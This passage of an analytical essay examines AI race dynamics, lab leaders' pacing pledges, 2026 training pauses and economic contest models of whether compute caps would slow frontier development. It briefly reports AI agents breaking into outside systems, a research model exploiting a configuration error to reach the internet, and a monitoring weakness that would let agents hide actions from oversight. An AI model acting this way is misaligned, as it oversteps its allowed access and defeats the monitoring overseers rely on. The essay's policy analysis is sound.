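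Fudenberg and Koh start from an exchange between Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, which is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. According to Transformer, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that a somewhat slower pace would be better, but only Hassabis endorsed a pause, and he did so in another panel.

When the interviewer told Amodei he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work that out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

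Amodei's essay on pacing came out four days later. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours. Hassabis said that the essay pointed towards the right path but that the details still needed work. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called for mechanisms "to make this more than just talk". David Sacks, the investor who advises Trump, questioned Amodei's motives.

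Such replies may be only weak evidence that a rival would stop, because endorsing pacing commits nobody to stopping. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, which could mean a delay of any length. As a made-up example, suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival would really stop. Suppose also that a willing rival would endorse pacing 95 percent of the time and an unwilling one 60 percent of the time, since it would lose nothing by doing so. Hearing the endorsement should then raise the company's estimate only to about 40 percent, still below the 44 percent needed in the milder example.

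Altman's promise about evaluators is better evidence, because a company that planned to race would dislike having outsiders watch it. If 90 percent of willing rivals would make that promise but only 20 percent of unwilling ones, the promise should raise the same estimate from 30 to 66 percent. The estimate should rise further if the company then lets the evaluators in.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable, once included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that other companies had adopted similar policies within a few months, and that Anthropic's commitments had held up pretty well so far. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant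 lead over a competitor.

One can defend the change on the grounds that a company that will pause whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to pause, and neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models requires unconditional restraint. But if Amodei is right that competitors copy Anthropic's policies, they may copy the condition about leads. If every company would pause only with a significant lead over the others, at most one could pause at any time, and in a close race none would. A promise to pause when rivals verifiably pause would do much more to make joint restraint possible.

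The heads of the leading American AI companies have fairly good reason to think the others would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. They have much less reason to think any of them would stop first, and American officials talk as if China never would. If trust is too low, companies won't hold each other to a voluntary ceiling on capability, even if they can see clearly what the others are doing. A rigid, government-enforced spending cap doesn't depend on trust between companies, but a cap across borders would require governments to trust each other.

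### Does anyone see and answer a pause?

Between July and September 2026, two leading developers held back, which gives a rare chance to see what happens when a developer does so. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some internal uses of its frontier models that involved running code or accessing the internet.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company said that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring added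 an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, and a less careful rival could avoid using that extra compute.

Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both companies told the public about a pause only after it had been under way for some time or had ended.

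News of a restart can spread even more slowly. OpenAI says its largest run resumed on 28 August, but more than two weeks later The Indian Express still described it as reportedly on hold.

OpenAI's September pause is the clearest example. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models. The public knew by 25 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. But OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October. For those 22 days, twice the length of the pause, a competitor relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused.

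A detection lag of a few days is short by the standards of *Racing to Ruin*, but its model assumes that companies never restart after stopping. Because real companies can restart, a pacing agreement among them depends on rivals noticing a restart quickly, which seems to be what rivals were least able to do here.

Outside evaluators could shorten this lag, but only if they are allowed to tell the other companies what they find. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that their pilot review, done months earlier in the year, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. For a pacing agreement, a simple notice that training had resumed would be more useful than a detailed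 report published half a year later.

It is harder to tell whether anyone responded to the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. Neither launch shows that the company refused to slow down, because both must have trained their models earlier and a launch reveals little about what a company is training at the time.

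Two companies may still be cooperating when one pauses and the other keeps developing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, both can do better by taking turns, with one developing while the other waits, than by developing side by side. Observers who saw one company pause and the other advance couldn't tell turn-taking from racing without knowing what each company expected to happen next.

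Altman promised within a day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. This is the closest public example of a developer responding to a rival's pause, although Anthropic had made an offer and had not paused. It shows that a company can respond quickly to another's public commitment, at least when the commitment concerns transparency and doesn't require the company to stop anything.

The two companies' pauses in the same summer don't establish that one company's restraint causes another's. Each had discovered that its own agents were getting into systems they shouldn't have reached, which was reason enough to stop regardless of what the other did. The Hugging Face attack was also widely known in the industry, and a shared shock like that can lead companies to pause at the same time even if neither is imitating the other.

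A better test would need a company that paused on a known date for its own reasons, and a record of how its rivals used their compute before and after the pause. Nobody outside the companies has such a record. Embedded evaluators could collect one, and it might be worth asking for it before the next pause.

Until then, very little evidence supports the assumption that companies respond to each other's restraint, although it is reasonable to assume that they eventually see it. If they see it but don't respond, a company that slows down first bears the whole burden and gains only whatever safety its own delay provides. Voluntary caps, and any agreement that relies on the threat to resume racing, would then hold less well than the pacing models predict. That threat works only if the other side would notice a breach in time and actually resume racing, which no developer has yet had to do.

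## Prizes, costs and leads in the AI industry

A developer's response to a cap also depends on what it can win, what winning costs and how far ahead its rivals are. Contest models use simple assumptions about all three, which can be roughly checked against company accounts and benchmark scores from 2025 and 2026.

### One prize or several?

Most contest models give the whole prize to one winner, but so far at least two companies have shared the revenue from frontier AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The real gap is smaller because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales, as the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*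 (2026) explains.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. By its figures, Anthropic's share rose from about 30 percent to 62 percent. OpenAI lost its lead, but its revenue still roughly doubled, whereas in a winner-take-all contest it would have earned nothing.

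A lead also doesn't last long. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20 percent in September. The market looks more like a series of small prizes than one big one, and each goes mostly to companies with a good recent model. A company that misses one can try again a few months later, though it can't stop doing research for long.

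However, second place may not be profitable. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, while Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion*.

People who expect a single prize usually expect it later, when some company automates AI research. According to the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan in its registration statement, and claims that the company will lose to rivals without it.

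Suppose a company is seven weeks ahead of its rival when automation makes its research ten times faster, and the rival automates seven weeks later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 70 weeks at the old speed, so the capability gap has grown tenfold. But if the rival follows the same path, it is still only seven weeks behind. For the lead to last, the leader would have to use those weeks to shut the rival out, for example by buying up chips, winning over the rival's customers or disabling its systems, and nobody knows whether that is enough time.

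Company valuations don't show whether investors expect a single winner in AI. Anthropic's market value reached $1.8 trillion after it listed its shares in November, against $1.27 trillion for OpenAI in private trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Investors may value OpenAI so highly, even in second place, because they expect the two companies to share the market, or because they expect one to win everything and can't tell which.

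### How much of the racing comes from the prize

In his paper on prizes, Gan tries to work out how much of the racing comes from the contest itself by asking how much safety a company would demand in return for one more month of delay. In his example with three companies, a month's delay by all three would have to cut cumulative hazard by 0.083, which would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

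The 8.3 percent has three parts:

- 0.25 for discounting, because profits that arrive a month later are worth slightly less.
- 0.5 for harm to others. A company that slows down also makes its two rivals safer, but it counts only its own third of the benefit. It therefore demands 0.75 where the three together would settle for 0.25.
- 7.5 for the contest, because a company that delays alone is less likely to win the prize.

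The general formula is

required cut in hazard = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. The prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain is π, which Gan assumes to be one half. The remaining term, κ, measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and he sets it at 0.075 a month.

The contest's share looks so large partly because it includes some of the harm to others. A month's delay lowers a company's expected payoff by only 2.5 percent, through lost chances of winning. But because the company counts only a third of the safety it creates, it demands three times that much safety in return for the delay. The contest's importance therefore depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the companies' best common pace if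 he removes it first, but only 39 percent if he removes the harm to others first. The average of the two is 65 percent.

Gan infers the 7.5 from an assumption that racing companies put half their compute into research. He finds that discounting and harm to others can't explain that much research, so he attributes the rest to the contest. The assumption is reasonable, since OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But real companies, unlike those in Gan's model, earn money from customers and would do some research just to have a better product to sell. They would still have this reason to do research under a cap on everyone, even though the cap would remove the fear of falling behind.

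The results are very sensitive to the size of the prize and the number of companies. The table shows how the results change when Gan varies one of these and holds κ fixed.

| Case | Compute used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, prize is half of what is at stake | 50% | 75% |
| Prize is a quarter | 8% | 49% |
| Prize is three-quarters | 95% | 81% |
| Two companies | 11% | 53% |
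| Four companies | 95% | 81% |

They also depend on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a company demands only 1.7 percent, and the contest's part is about 1. Below about 12 percent, discounting and harm to others are enough to explain the racing without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race. If developers race because they think the danger is small, they will see a cap as a burden with little benefit and have less reason to support or obey it.

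If the contest does drive the racing, it matters a lot whether a cap covers everyone. In Gan's model, limiting all three companies to using 5 percent of their compute for research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. If only one company accepts the limit, its rivals still use 44 percent of theirs for research, and the chance falls only to 65 percent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit research. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, since every company still gains as much from speeding up as before.

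### Does speed serve the fastest?

Contest models rest on the assumption that winning is worth having. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputed this in TIME in 2023. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of the AI race may be the AI itself. Going fast could then be a mistake even for a purely self-interested company.

Grace says the answer depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one developer's caution protects the others, how bad it is to come second, how much danger each extra racer adds, and how rivals respond. She compares developers to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them decides to sprint because Bob might do it anyway and he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob, but his own running could break the ice under them both.

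A made-up example shows how much the value of coming second matters. Two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. The chance of a disaster that ruins both is 10 percent if both are careful, 25 percent if one rushes and 40 percent if both do. Coming first is worth 100. A developer that rushes alone comes first 75 percent of the time, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

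| What the developer and its rival do | Second place worth nothing | Second place worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 45 | 72 |
| It rushes, rival is careful | 56 | 68 |
| It is careful, rival rushes | 19 | 53 |
| Both rush | 30 | 48 |

When second place is worth nothing, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and both developers end up with 30 when they could have had 45. When second place is worth 60, being careful is better whatever the rival does, although the danger is the same. Grace's argument is therefore much stronger if several companies can keep sharing the market than if the first to automate research takes everything.

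Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what developers are doing from what is in their interests. Heavy spending on AI shows that companies believe moving fast benefits them, but they could be wrong. Several cities could similarly compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses held treasure or enemy soldiers, and the effort each city made would be no evidence of what was inside.

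If Grace is right, a company loses little by obeying a cap and gains little by cheating. It might even slow down without a cap if it had good evidence of the danger. But if second place is worthless, a cap has to make companies act against their own interests, which takes much stricter enforcement.

### How unequal are the rivals?

Che and Gale's result, in which a cap raises total spending, requires a clear leader. The AI industry had one in 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after its release. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

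The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that a new model has taken the lead 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. That count includes companies that overtook their own models. The lead has passed from one company to another 12 times, according to Globaia. By late November 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 174, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

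Followers aren't far behind the leaders. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The lag is longer in some fields, such as hacking, where it is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

In Gan's model, a four-month lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by only about 1.35. He also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all choose to slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real companies keep their best work private for months, so the effect is much weaker.

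AI developers differ more in compute than in test scores. Epoch AI's median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025, measured in H100 chips, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI.

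As a rough test of how unequal these five companies are, suppose each one's value for winning is proportional to its compute. A new calculation with the formulas from Che and Gale's model shows that a cap would then raise total spending only if it were between 95 and 100 percent of the leader's average spending without a cap, and by at most 5 percent. A lower cap would bring the three smaller companies into the race, but total spending would stay below its uncapped level. The five companies therefore seem similar enough for a cap to reduce total spending, as its supporters hope, unless it is very loose.

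The test is crude because a company with fewer chips may want to win just as much. It also leaves out China, where the gap is wider. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. If one of two rivals values the prize ten times as highly as the other, caps between 55 and 100 percent of the leader's former average spending would raise total spending, by up to 82 percent. But revenue is a poor measure of how much a Chinese company wants to win, especially if its government wants it to.

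The companies also differ in how much money they have to invest, though no one company is clearly ahead. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, while OpenAI was still raising money to cover much larger losses. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits.

### Do costs rise steeply?

If costs are convex, a cap can also backfire by raising total effort even while it lowers spending. Whether AI companies have convex costs depends on how one measures effort.

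Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If compute alone had produced the gains, each further point would have taken about 10 percent more compute than the last. Better algorithms produced some of the gains, so the true increase per point is larger. By this measure, costs are clearly convex.

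If effort is measured by the value of what a company builds, costs look closer to linear. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025, growing about as fast as OpenAI's compute. Each extra point on the index costs more than the one before, but it also seems to bring in more money.

Convex costs matter less when there are few rivals. In the earlier example with quadratic costs, a cap didn't raise average effort until there were about nine developers. Only a handful of companies compete at the frontier. A sudden steep rise in costs could still matter with fewer developers.

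A shortage of chips and electricity could cause such a rise. The number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre owners expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but that even this wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. Much of the supply depends on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which Anthropic named as a risk to its business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

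When chips are this scarce, a company that spends more mostly outbids others for the same chips. A cap on research compute would free chips from the biggest research programmes. Companies below the cap could buy some of them and do more research, but with so much unmet demand, most of the freed chips would probably go to serving customers.

Financing seems to limit the growth of AI compute less than chips do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop that growth.

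Long contracts affect how a cap would work. Anthropic has commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to pay half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A company has to pay for most of these chips however it uses them, so using them for research costs it only the revenue it could have earned from customers. A cap on research use could therefore slow research at once but leave total spending almost unchanged for years. A cap on total spending might force companies to break their contracts, unless the law exempted existing ones.

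### Does the biggest spender win?

To tell whether the all-pay auction or the lottery contest fits better, we need to know whether the winners spent the most. Frequent changes of leader don't show this, because two equal rivals each win half the time in both models.

In Epoch's table of models, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147 after training with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150 with about an eighth as much computation. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December, scored almost the same as Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's computation. Epoch calls the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and DeepSeek had five more months than xAI to learn from other companies' models. Still, the largest of these training runs clearly didn't guarantee the best model.

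Developers with more total compute also don't seem to lead consistently. Anthropic finished 2025 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, then passed OpenAI in revenue and caught up in test scores. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but its models have led only some of the time. Google rents out many of its chips and uses others for its own products, so DeepMind gets only part of them.

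One or two upsets are too few to measure how much luck affects who wins. In Tullock's formula, a company with OpenAI's compute would beat one with Anthropic's 59 percent of the time if R were 1, as in the simple lottery. It would win 76 percent of the time if R were 3, which is high enough for Che and Gale's effect to appear when rivals are very unequal. The smaller company's success in 2026 is unsurprising at either value of R.

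A company still seems to need to spend a great deal to compete for the lead. The companies that take turns in the lead are among the few with hundreds of thousands of chips or more. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, where most of those chips are. Among companies that spend enough to compete, luck, talent and research choices seem to decide much of the outcome.

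The lottery contest therefore fits today's market better than the auction. The auction might fit a race to automate research if a lead of a few weeks were enough to win the whole prize. But luck could still determine who automated research first, and in that case a cap would be unlikely to raise total spending, even with a single large prize.

### How many serious contenders?

Parekh describes the frontier as a race between only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, while Epoch tracks the compute of five American developers. The right number of competitors for a contest model is somewhere between two and five, since a company can own many chips and still have little chance of winning.

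Test scores from the first half of 2026 help to separate them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was within a point of the best model available when it came out in February. In April, Meta's Muse Spark was about three points behind, or three months of progress at the usual rate. Grok 4.3 was nine points behind that month, or nearly eight months of progress. The best Chinese models were about as far behind as Grok. By this measure, three developers were leading, with Meta close behind.

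SpaceXAI may be partly withdrawing from the race. It has agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion in total, with Anthropic paying about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Epoch reports that SpaceXAI also rents capacity to Google.

SpaceXAI's decision to rent out chips looks a lot like discouragement, though the rent may simply have been high enough to justify it. If a cap lowered the amount of compute Anthropic could use for research, SpaceXAI might find fewer customers for its chips and have a better chance of winning, and so use more of the chips for its own models. That would add a contender, as a cap can in Che and Gale's model, but the new contender would be subject to the same cap.

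In Gan's model, adding a third or fourth company also gives each company more to gain by breaking a cap, though an enforced cap can still hold research down with four. To accept a month of delay, a company demands a hazard reduction of 5.0 percent when there are two companies, 8.3 percent when there are three and 10.6 percent when there are four. When Gan instead assumes that every new company adds its own danger, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in his examples.

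### Assumptions and evidence

In this table, racing means total spending unless the last column names another measure.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | What it suggests a cap would do |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | Two companies share most of the revenue and have swapped places. Nobody has fully automated AI research. | Lower racing today. It could raise it if automation makes a small lead decisive. |
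| Companies race mainly for the prize | Gan attributes 7.5 of 8.3 percent to the contest, but he infers this from an assumed research share. | Slow the frontier if it binds everyone, and much less if it binds one company. |
| Speed benefits the fastest company | This depends on the danger and on the value of second place, and both are in dispute. | Slow the frontier. Companies have less reason to cheat if Grace is right. |
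| Rivals are alike | The top American companies are close in test scores and fairly close in compute. Chinese companies earn far less. | Lower racing among the American leaders. A loose cap could raise it if a much weaker rival matters. |
| Costs rise steeply | Each point on Epoch's index takes more compute than the last, and chips are scarce. Revenue has grown about as fast as compute. | Lower spending. Total research effort could rise near a supply limit, but this is unlikely with so few companies. |
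| The biggest spender wins | GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute. Anthropic caught OpenAI with fewer chips. | Lower racing. |
| There are few contenders | Three or four companies are close to the frontier, and SpaceXAI rents chips to its rivals. | Lower racing, unless the cap draws in several new contenders. |
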